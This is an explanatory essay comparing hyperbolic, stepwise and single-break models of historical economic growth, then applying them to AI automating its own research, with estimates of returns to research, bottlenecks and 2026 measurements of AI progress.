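Kremer's feedback loop implies that growth sped up gradually, while Hanson's growth modes imply separate jumps. A third description has only one jump, around the Industrial Revolution. All three imply that growth is far faster now than in 10,000 BC, so the evidence that could distinguish them comes from the period between the first farms and about 1700.

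### What each description predicts before 1700

World population rose about 150-fold, from about 4 million in 10,000 BC to roughly 600 million in 1700. If the growth rate was proportional to population, as Kremer argues, the growth rate also rose about 150-fold, from 0.002% to 0.3% a year on his fitted line. Roodman estimates a weaker effect, with the growth rate proportional to population raised to the power 0.55, which implies a 16-fold rise in the growth rate.

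| Description | Growth rate from 10,000 BC to 1700 | The Industrial Revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Single hyperbola, B = 1 | Rises about 150-fold | A steeper part of the same curve |
| Single hyperbola, B = 0.55 | Rises about 16-fold | A steeper part of the same curve |
| Series of exponentials | Jumps once as farming takes over, then stays constant (about 0.08% a year in Hanson's fit) | Another jump |
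| Single break | No lasting rise | The only jump |

The separate-jumps and one-break descriptions differ only over whether farming permanently raised growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, suggests that anyone who believes in a break around the Industrial Revolution should probably also allow for one around 10,000 BC. The main dispute is therefore whether growth rose gradually during the farming era.

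### Garfinkel's case against the hyperbola

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (September 2020), Ben Garfinkel examined estimates of premodern growth and found very little empirical support for a hyperbolic trend before the Industrial Revolution. He concluded that a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well.

As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Those years make up about four-fifths of the period in dispute. Christiano added that such figures often reflect their compilers' ideas about how populations grow. When they do, fitting a curve to the figures is partly a test of those ideas.

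Even taken at face value, the figures show no clear acceleration. Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic equation to the data up to 1700 and estimated B at between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes exponential growth (B = 0) but not Kremer's value of 1. As he added later dates one at a time, B did not become significantly greater than zero until about 1750. Giving longer intervals more weight made B significantly positive for most of the period, but mainly because of one interval, 10,000 to 5000 BC, when population hardly grew. A jump in growth as farming spread would also make B positive.

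Kremer's estimate of B used data that included the industrial era, and Garfinkel thinks people have read too much into it. If population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown by 2% a year, the equation would still give a positive B, even though growth had changed only once. Davidson fitted Roodman's model to shortened versions of the output data, the shortest starting in 1800, and it predicted eventual explosive growth every time. The model makes this forecast even without the ancient figures, so the forecast is not evidence that growth accelerated in ancient times.

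Garfinkel also looked at radiocarbon-based population estimates for separate regions, including China. Most of the graphs show a short, steep burst of growth, which archaeologists often attribute to the start of intensive farming. In many, population then levels off or falls. Averaged over the few thousand years around each burst, growth was about as fast as the usual estimates for AD 1 to 1500, whereas under a hyperbola with B = 1 it would have been much slower. But he relied on published graphs and summary figures instead of fitting the data himself. He later gave about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon data cannot help at all in choosing between the descriptions.

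Garfinkel also questions the role of innovation, which drives growth in Kremer's model. From his reading on China between AD 200 and 1800, he attributes much of its growth to new crops, land reclamation and wider markets, while improvements in tools and methods seem to have mattered less. Farmers adopted fast-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, and later maize and potatoes from the Americas. They also turned marshes into paddies and terraced hillsides. Roodman replied that economists count institutions and everything else that raises output from given inputs as technology, and that more people try out more arrangements. This answer works better for crops and markets than for land, because farmers can drain a marsh only once, whereas any number of them can plant a new kind of rice.

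Garfinkel found, too, that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if one of its parameters comes from more recent data. Figures in Davidson's report show how this can happen. From twentieth-century American research, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated φ, which measures how much existing technology helps with further invention, at −2.1. With Kremer's land share of one-third, and no duplication among inventors, the scale effect is then

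B = 1 − 1/3 × (1 + 2.1) = −0.03

and growth does not accelerate. With φ at 0.5, the value that Charles Jones chose to match the last 10,000 years, B is 0.83. Modern American laboratories are a poor guide to how ancient farmers invented things, and one-third is a high estimate of land's share. At one-quarter, B would be about 0.2 even with Bloom's figure. The calculation doesn't refute the model, but it does show that the feedback loop alone does not guarantee acceleration.

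### How one figure reverses the trend

Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data. He pointed out that the apparent acceleration after AD 1 would disappear if the population estimate for that year were off by a factor of 1.5. Kremer's figures are 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500.

| Population in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1 to 1500 | Change after AD 1 |
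|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% | 1.6 times as fast |
| 231 million | 0.041% | 0.041% | None |
| 255 million (1.5 times 170 million) | 0.042% | 0.034% | About 18% slower |

An error of 36% in the middle figure is enough to remove the acceleration. That figure ends one interval and begins the next, so raising it increases the rate of growth in the first and reduces it in the second. The second rate changes more because the difference is spread over 1,500 years instead of 10,000.

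The choice of dates also matters. On Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.12% a year in the thousand years before AD 1, about twice the average for the next 1,500 years. Growth after AD 1 was therefore faster than the average for the previous ten thousand years, but slower than the average for the previous thousand.

Christiano thinks the widely spaced comparison is the right one because it is less sensitive to noise. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate from 10,000 BC to AD 1 would have multiplied it 13,000-fold. Only about 13,000 people would then have been alive in 10,000 BC, which no plausible error in the estimates could explain. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase before AD 1, which is not far from Kremer's 42.5-fold. Constant growth in the farming era is therefore believable only if the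 modern acceleration had begun by about 1500, well before the first steam engines.

### Whether the simpler curve deserves the benefit of the doubt

With data this poor, the choice depends heavily on which description seemed more likely beforehand. Christiano favours continuous acceleration with random variation, partly because a series of three exponentials has about twice as many parameters. Extra parameters can make a model fit the data better even if it is wrong. They also make any particular version of the model less probable at the outset, because each parameter could have taken many other values. Two unrelated exponentials spliced together still looked like good fits when he tried them on series he knew came from continuous, noisy growth.

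Garfinkel gives more weight to what economic historians say about how these societies worked. Foragers who keep moving cannot accumulate much capital, whereas farmers can own draught animals and improve fields. Premodern farming economies depended on plants for nearly all their energy and had almost no organised research. He doubts that one equation with fixed parameters could describe foraging, farming and industrial economies. He also suspects that when a growth rate has recently risen, a hyperbola will often be the simplest curve that fits the past data but still predict later growth badly.

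Christiano objected that a long list of differences makes a sudden break less likely unless something made them all change together. If they changed at different times, growth would have accelerated gradually. Garfinkel answered that they did change within the same few centuries, and that historians link them causally. In Robert Allen's account, expanding trade raised English wages. High wages and cheap coal then made labour-saving machines profitable, and the machines led to sustained innovation. Garfinkel admitted that such accounts never fully satisfy him, and that coal cannot explain the faster growth between 1500 and 1800 because it mattered little before the nineteenth century.

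Christiano finds a jump more plausible for farming, because gathered food may fluctuate without much of a trend while farmed food increases steadily. So total food starts to grow faster once farming supplies a large share of it.

Formal models can also produce a break without a sudden invention. Davidson describes one by the economists Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott in which technology improves steadily. Production at first depends heavily on land, so each extra worker adds less output than the last. Once technology is good enough for firms to profit from methods that need less land, growth speeds up.

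### Growth after 1500, and the case of China

The records after 1500 are better, and Christiano argues that they show growth rising continuously, a pattern that three exponentials fit very badly. Hanson had the same problem and needed either a fourth curve or a very slow switch between modes. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like two exponentials added together, especially for the whole world, since countries industrialised at different times. The exact shape of the curve is also uncertain. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. The one-time arrival of American crops also raised populations after 1500.

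Christiano and Garfinkel also disagreed about how much weight to give recent centuries. Christiano's view is that growth tends to speed up once every so many doublings, so periods with more doublings contain more evidence. Population doubled about 6.7 times between 10,000 BC and 1500 and has doubled 4.3 times since, so the last 4% of the period contains 39% of the doublings. One commenter thought that Garfinkel's regressions reflected the view that accelerations are equally likely in any century, which would make the earlier period count for far more.

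Before the Industrial Revolution, China was technologically comparable to Britain and had roughly 30 times as many people, yet Garfinkel notes that a very large share of the key inventions came from Britain. This counts against a simple link between a country's population and its inventiveness, but Kremer's model covers all societies that share ideas and does not predict which of them will industrialise first. Garfinkel also compares the two Koreas, where the South's growth rate may have been about ten times the North's for much of their history, mostly because of institutions. If institutional barriers once held back every country, removing them could have caused a jump in growth.

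China's population surged in the eighteenth century, and Christiano asked whether China was heading for its own industrial revolution. Garfinkel attributed the surge mainly to American crops and trade. He cited estimates that between 1600 and 1840 China's industrial sector shrank by half and income per person by about a quarter. Christiano accepted that the surge looked like a blip, but added that with random fluctuations lasting around 500 years, China might well have started innovating again later. That is a fair defence of the model, but it makes the model hard to test, because if departures from the trend can last 500 years, the whole farming era contains only about twenty independent observations.

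Christiano also doubts that radiocarbon dates can settle the matter. The number of dates reflects how much people left behind, so a change in how people lived, such as the adoption of farming, can look like a change in population. He noted that the supposed turning points in different regions do not correspond to any one technology or event, and he suspects that researchers place the start of "intensive agriculture" wherever growth picks up. Garfinkel was unsure whether they do.

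### Roodman's reply: is B above zero?

Roodman thought Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim. Rejecting a B of 1 shows that the growth rate did not rise in proportion to size, but any B above zero still means superexponential growth that reaches infinity on a finite date. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question, and that he had switched between the two definitions in a potentially misleading way. He proposed as a test that the data from 5000 BC to 1700 should not give a B significantly below 0.5.

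His estimated range of −0.2 to 0.5 rules out Kremer's value but excludes Roodman's 0.55 only narrowly. The premodern figures are therefore good evidence against a strong scale effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Roodman criticised both Garfinkel and Hanson for having no systematic measure of how well a curve fits, since any curve fits if the errors can take any form. Random errors should fall on both sides of the curve, so a long run on one side suggests that the curve has the wrong shape. Kremer checked for such patterns. Roodman's own model treats the Industrial Revolution as an unlikely event, and he accepts that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes. He thinks there is a significant chance that all of those episodes are in the past.

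He objects mainly that adding exponentials together makes growth depend on the date instead of the state of the economy. Taken literally, such a sum implies that every later revolution had already begun 12,000 years ago, on a scale too small to notice. If an industrial economy had always doubled every 15 years and had reached Roodman's figure for world output in 2019, it would have been worth less than a dollar before about 1330. Garfinkel doesn't insist on exponentials, however. Of the alternatives to a hyperbola, he finds it most likely that growth in each era was irregular but stayed below a rough upper limit.

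### Later work on population records

Later archaeological research supports a mixture of these descriptions. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* finds repeated waves of accelerating growth over much of the past 12,000 years, among foragers as well as farmers. It attributes the waves to feedback between population and innovation, as in Kremer's model, but they tended to end in crisis. It proposes that industrial growth came from the same process with fossil fuels added. Freeman and colleagues report roughly exponential growth on nearly every continent, however people got their food. Recessions interrupted this growth, and some populations fluctuated around a constant size for centuries or millennia.

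A smooth curve fits these findings poorly in any one region, although local waves could still add up to a gently accelerating world total. A jump at the start of farming also fits the timing poorly, because farming's potential for explosive growth is hard to detect until several thousand years after the first crops, according to *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*.

Studies of world totals do not agree on one curve either. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rose roughly in line with the size of the economy in DeLong's series, which relies on the disputed population figures. *Socio-Economic Instability and the Scaling of Energy Use with Population Size* finds exponential growth between about 4000 and 1000 BC, superexponential growth around the middle of the twentieth century and a slowdown since about 1980.

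*Footprints to singularity* finds that exponential growth fits population poorly after 1500. A hyperbola fits, but the paper rejects it because it "lacks a physical rationale". It prefers a curve in which the growth rate rises exponentially as death rates fall. This curve comes within 10% of every population figure from 1700 to 1987 and never reaches infinity on a finite date. It also does not require larger populations to have more ideas, so a smooth acceleration since 1500 does not by itself establish Kremer's explanation.

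### What each description implies for another acceleration

If growth follows a single hyperbola, a larger economy normally grows faster, and the slowdown since the 1970s needs explaining. Growth could speed up again if something restored the broken link between output and the number of minds at work. Davidson calculates that world output growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within decades. When he changed Roodman's model to start from the actual recent growth rate, the median date for growth above 30% moved from 2043 to 2082, with an 80% range of 2035 to 2870.

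A series of exponentials implies that the growth rate will stay roughly constant until another mode begins. It can't be used to predict when that will happen or how fast the new mode will grow, unless one assumes, as Hanson does, that the earlier ratios will repeat. Roodman points out that, on Hanson's logic, yet another jump could follow within days and bring doublings in seconds. A model of separate jumps can therefore produce forecasts as extreme as those of a hyperbola.

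A single break gives the least reason to expect another acceleration, though how much reason depends on what caused the break. If industrialisation removed a barrier, such as dependence on plants for energy, other barriers may remain. A commenter on Garfinkel's post suggested instead that there are only so many transformative inventions and that people discovered most of them in the past 200 years, in which case growth would fall towards zero.

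Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, largely because advanced AI could cause explosive growth. In Cold Takes he writes that if Garfinkel were right, the forecast of infinite output this century would lose its basis. He thinks a good replacement forecast would still show a substantial chance of explosive growth, because if growth has shifted between distinct modes before, it could do so again. Even a mode that doubled output every two years would double it twenty times in forty years. His theoretical argument, that machines able to do research could speed up growth, doesn't rely on ancient data. He accepts that his overall case would be somewhat weaker, and calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to continuous acceleration.

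### The argument from ignorance

Davidson argues that not knowing why growth rose in the past is a reason to assign some probability to another rise. Someone in 1750 who ruled out growth of 3% because it had never exceeded 0.3% would have been wrong. People in 1600 could not have described the industrial processes that later raised growth, so failing to imagine the next cause is weak evidence that there won't be one. To rule out another jump, one would have to explain why growth rose before and why it cannot rise again.

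Economists who forecast growth mostly start from a shorter record. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The survey included growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but nothing about the longer acceleration. Davidson thinks there is about a 30% chance that world output will grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100, though he relies partly on theories of how AI would affect growth.

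Ignorance alone does not give a probability of another jump, because the estimate depends on whether one counts by years or by doublings of world output. Suppose there have been two jumps since 10,000 BC, one with farming and one with industry. That is one jump every 6,000 years, which gives about a 1% chance of another by 2100. World output has doubled about 15.5 times over the same period, so there has been one jump every 7.7 doublings. At 2.5% annual growth, output will double another 2.6 times by 2100, which gives a chance of about 29%. Leaving out farming, because the series starts with it, roughly halves both chances.

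Christiano prefers to count by doublings, but would raise the probability of continued stagnation because growth has been slow for decades. He describes the lesson of history as "maybe, maybe not" and says that accepting all of Garfinkel's findings would not change it. Garfinkel's view is closer to this than his criticism suggests. He thinks that if growth has jumped twice, a forecast based only on that record should give more than a 50% chance of at least one more jump, though he sets no deadline. Neither estimate covers how large the jump would be or how long it would take.

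## Putting AI in the place of people in the feedback loop

One argument for faster growth is that AI could restore the loop between output and inventors, which broke when richer families chose to have fewer children. If AI systems could do research and most other work, money could buy more workers directly, in the form of computers. Davidson describes a loop in which more ideas raise output, more output pays for more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. This argument does not depend on which curve best fits past growth.

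Growth could speed up without faster research if machines could do ordinary work. Suppose a factory doubles its machines but keeps the same workers. If capital earns a third of income, output rises by only 26% under the usual formula, because each worker now has more machines than they can use well. If the machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling them doubles output, and the factory can use the extra output to buy more machines. Davidson found that a wide range of standard growth models produce explosive growth once capital can replace labour this well.

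He defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. He considers it plausible this century but far from certain. He thinks stagnation is plausible too, because the number of human researchers will grow more slowly as population growth falls.

### Jones's equation with AI researchers

Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the equation that several recent studies of AI have taken from Charles Jones:

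growth rate of A = δ × L^ψ / A^d

Here A is the level of technology (in this case AI software), L is the number of researchers, and δ is each researcher's productivity. As before, ψ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent d measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and equals 1 − φ in the earlier notation. (Ord writes λ for ψ and β for d.) If L is fixed and d is positive, growth slows as technology improves.

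Now let AI systems do all the research, and let A stand for their efficiency, meaning how much work they do with a given amount of computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers:

L = C × A

where C is the computing power available for research. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^ψ × A^(ψ − d)

This is the hyperbolic equation again, with scale effect B = ψ − d. Even with no new computers, progress accelerates if ψ is greater than d. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = ψ / d is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

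Suppose efficiency takes a year to double the first time. If ψ is 0.8 and d is 0.5, each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before. The tenth takes less than two months, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after 5.3 years. If ψ is 0.5 and d is 0.8, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, and the tenth takes six and a half years. The number of AI researchers still grows in this case, but ideas get harder to find at a faster rate.

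Ord points out that this equation describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, because A measures only how efficiently AI systems run. He treats it as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also make their successors smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a less optimistic model, in which returns have to be above 1 for capability as well as efficiency. If capability stalls, progress has to wait for humans to do what AI cannot. If efficiency stalls, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, as if population had stopped growing in Jones's original model.

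### How strong the loop might be

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. AI work grows because models get smarter, become cheaper to run and have more computers to run on. This growth may hardly affect total research effort for a long time. Suppose AI does 0.1% as much research as people do, and this amount grows 20-fold a year. AI then does 2% as much as people after one year, 40% after two and eight times as much after three. If AI work can replace human research, steady growth in AI work can therefore suddenly increase total research effort.

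In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether AI progress could accelerate without more computers once AI can do everything a remote researcher does. They compare past improvements in software with the growth in research effort behind them. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the computing power needed to run image-recognition software at a given level of performance fell to an eighteenth, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If research effort had doubled every 20 months, r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, would be about 1.3. They find that r is probably above 1 across several areas of computing, and that AI could become dramatically more advanced within months.

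Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate how quickly progress would speed up. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research, where the central values of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, ψ is 1.40 and d is 1.01, so B is 0.39. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. If AI took over all the research and nothing else held it back, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, and what now takes a year would take five weeks.

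By the same equation, a year of progress in a day would come less than two months later. But software would have to become 3.7 million times as efficient as it was at the start, compared with about 370 times for a tenfold speed-up. The scale effect is weaker than the 0.55 that Roodman estimated for world output. The explosion takes months instead of decades because software already improves so quickly.

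These estimates are very uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90% range for r includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The average ψ of 1.40 is surprising because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas Jones's model assumes that researchers get in each other's way. Steady past growth mostly determines the ratio between ψ and d, not their separate values. With the same ratio and a ψ of 1, a tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

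The number of AI systems doing research, at least, could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In one test, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million.

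All of these calculations begin after AI has taken over the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. They multiply three quantities:

- how much software efficiency improves for a given increase in research effort
- how much better AI models become as software gets more efficient
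- how much research effort rises when AI models get better

They set the first at 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They estimate that tripling software efficiency adds about seven points. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

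The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high. Respondents to a separate survey reported that AI about doubled their productivity, or 4.4% per point, and METR (2026) notes that both surveys come with strong warnings about such self-reports. But the effect of each point has been growing, so Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

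### The tasks that AI cannot do

The strongest economic objection is that the work AI has not automated could limit growth. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* summarises their argument, rapid progress in some tasks cannot sustain overall growth while other essential tasks lag behind. Charles Jones has since called the lagging tasks weak links.

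Even infinite progress on 90% of the work produces only a limited, one-time gain if people must still do the rest. Suppose a company has 100 workers, ten on each of ten tasks, and every product needs all ten tasks. AI then takes over nine of the tasks and can do as much of them as needed. The 90 workers who did them move to the tenth task, and output rises tenfold. From then on, output can grow only as fast as people get better at the last task, perhaps by 2% a year. If the change takes 20 years, it adds about 12% a year to growth during that time and nothing afterwards.

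The same arithmetic applies to time. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at their old speed, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

| Share of work automated | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

If a year of progress had to fit into a day, people could do at most 0.27% of the original work, even if AI did the rest instantly. In a working year of 2,000 hours, that is about five and a half hours.

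AI research may have weak links. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which could produce a burst of growth that ends when the less improved parts make up most of the cost. Some parts also have little room to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

The usual reply is that automation will not stop at 90%. Each step down the table's last column raises the limit, so growth can continue if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues report that Davidson and three co-authors have shown that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Companies can also redesign their work to need less of whatever is scarce, which the formula leaves out. But nobody has good data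 on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will matter.

Even with the bottleneck, the example gives a tenfold speed-up, which is as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast. Weak links are therefore a much more serious objection to a 365-fold speed-up than to a tenfold one.

### Harder ideas and scarce computers

In fields from farming to computer chips, keeping up the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that a fully automated AI workforce could grow 100-fold within months or years at the current pace of efficiency gains, while the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. American income per person grew no faster as the number of researchers rose, so the extra researchers seem only to have made up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

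This does not rule out a large speed-up. If AI researchers multiplied 100-fold in two years and made as much progress as the human researchers did in 70, progress would be 35 times faster. The comparison assumes that researchers working at the same time can achieve as much as researchers who had decades to build on each other's results. If many discoveries can only be made after earlier ones, the speed-up would be smaller.

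An experiment by METR shows how hard it can be to improve software that people have already optimised. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers made 82 improvements, which cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models a late version of the program and up to $10,000 each to improve it. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, while two older models did not make it any faster. METR estimates, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 on each 1% gain, so $10,000 of human effort would have made the program about 4% faster. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

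AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A million more researchers would not help much if they all had to wait for the same chips. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues say researchers don't yet know whether experiments have to grow this way.

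Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. But better algorithms also make the largest training runs more productive, so if useful experiments have to keep pace with those runs, efficiency gains do not remove the bottleneck. A better answer is that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from much smaller experiments, and AI may improve these predictions.

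Some algorithms also work well only with a lot of computing power. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in little runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but any further improvement in A has no effect until T increases. This possibility also weakens the estimates of r. Past software improved while computing power was growing rapidly, so the estimates may credit software with gains that needed more computers. On the other hand, most of them leave out improvements made after the main training run, which could mean that r is higher than it looks.

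Developers could escape the limit by buying more computers, and AI revenue helps to pay for them. This wider loop is slower because companies have to build factories and data centres, and it also faces political resistance. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled after local opposition.

Forecasters have given a fast acceleration modest odds. In August 2025, METR asked whether growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware and software, would triple by 2029. Experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and forecasters with a strong record gave it 8%. Jack Clark of Anthropic was more confident about automation itself. In May 2026, he gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

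### What the measurements of 2026 count

Several measures suggest that AI progress accelerated in 2026, but few of them show that AI caused it.

The most dramatic figure is METR's calculation, from OpenAI's data, that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The loss measures its errors, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the company's latest models.

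The factor of seven is so large partly because the earlier period was slow. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet AI improved greatly in those years, mainly because developers trained models to reason step by step before answering. Such reasoning does not lower the loss, a weakness of the measure that OpenAI acknowledges, according to Mint's *Explained*. Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts this.

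The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the faster fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. The figures are therefore strong evidence that pretraining has sped up, but weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

Tests of what AI models can do point to an earlier acceleration with a different cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

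The Epoch Capabilities Index is useful for comparing models, but it has no natural unit. A gain from 140 to 150 may not be the same improvement as one from 150 to 160, so a bend in the curve depends partly on how the scale was built. The choice of tests also matters. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's version of the index differs from Epoch's because it includes more coding and more tasks that AI carries out independently.

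Anthropic's estimate of how much research its model Claude leads comes closer to measuring the loop itself. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. This share doesn't measure how much faster research went. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps people with the other 74%, so the true effect could be larger.

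METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is the closest thing to a direct measure of acceleration. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the following 12 months, according to Globaia, although METR changed its view on this several times during the assessment.

| Measure | What it counts | Result | Main limitation |
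|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss, OpenAI | Errors in predicting text | Falling about 7 times faster since early 2026 | Leaves out reasoning, and automation explains only part of the change |
| Capability measures, Epoch AI | Performance on tests | Acceleration in 3 of 4 | Reasoning models drove it |
| Share of research led by Claude, Anthropic | Work done with little supervision | 1% to 26% in five months | Does not measure speed |
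| Computing power for coding by AI, OpenAI | Share of research computing | Up 100-fold in six months | Measures use, not results |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Pace of AI improvement | About twice as fast as a year earlier | Partly a matter of judgement, with much of the evidence redacted |

### A fast sector in a slow economy

The wider economy shows no comparable acceleration. The United Nations forecasts growth of only 2.5% for 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. That output gain would add less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth.

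Forecasts of AI's effect on economic output in the coming decades range from a few extra percent to explosive growth. O'Neill and colleagues explain that the low forecasts consider only existing models, such as GPT-4, and assume that businesses adopt them slowly, while the high forecasts assume that AI will be able to do almost any intellectual work and improve itself. Slow growth today is consistent with both sets of forecasts.

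The contrast resembles the one in Britain around 1800, when cotton grew far faster than most industries but was too small, and its price fell too much, to raise national growth by much. AI is also getting cheaper quickly. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task.

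Suppose an industry makes up 0.1% of the economy and triples its output every year. If its price stays the same, it adds 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second and about 1.8 in the third. If its price falls by two-thirds each year, its share stays at 0.1%, and it adds only 0.2 points every year. Official output can also leave out much of what users gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study which found that generative AI is worth substantially more to consumers than the revenue it brings in.

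AI systems produce research and computer code, which developers use to build better AI systems. This could let an AI industry keep accelerating in a way that the cotton industry could not, because the cloth that mills produced did not help anyone invent a better spinning machine.

Even then, the rest of the economy might not grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve AI from the broad ones that raise economic output. Software can quickly check whether a new training method works, so AI may become very good at AI research while improving slowly at jobs such as nursing or construction. In that case, AI research could speed up greatly while GDP growth stayed near 3%.

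Ordinary GDP growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against a feedback loop inside AI companies, where such a loop would probably begin. It is much better evidence that AI has not yet sped up the economy as a whole. Steam power took about 80 years to spread widely enough for its effect on British growth to peak. If AI spread as widely, productivity would grow faster in industries that use AI but do not make it. So far, most executives in those industries report no change.

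## How short one turn of the loop can become

AI companies improve their systems in steps. Developers train a model, the model helps them find better methods, and they use those methods to train its successor. The generation time is how long one turn of this loop takes. The equations in the previous section leave it out because they treat progress as continuous, as if every improvement took effect immediately.

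Whether a year of progress could fit into a day depends on how long each turn takes as well as on how much it achieves:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(gain per turn)

The gain is the factor by which one turn multiplies whatever is growing. A loop that takes a year and quadruples output has a doubling time of six months, the same as a loop that takes six months and doubles it.

If the world economy grew 365 times faster, it would double every 15 days instead of every 15 years. Longer turns of the loop would each need to produce much larger gains to keep up that pace.

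| Length of one turn | Growth needed per turn |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 4.7% |
| 15 days | 2-fold |
| 3 months | Almost 70-fold |
| 1 year | About 20 million-fold |

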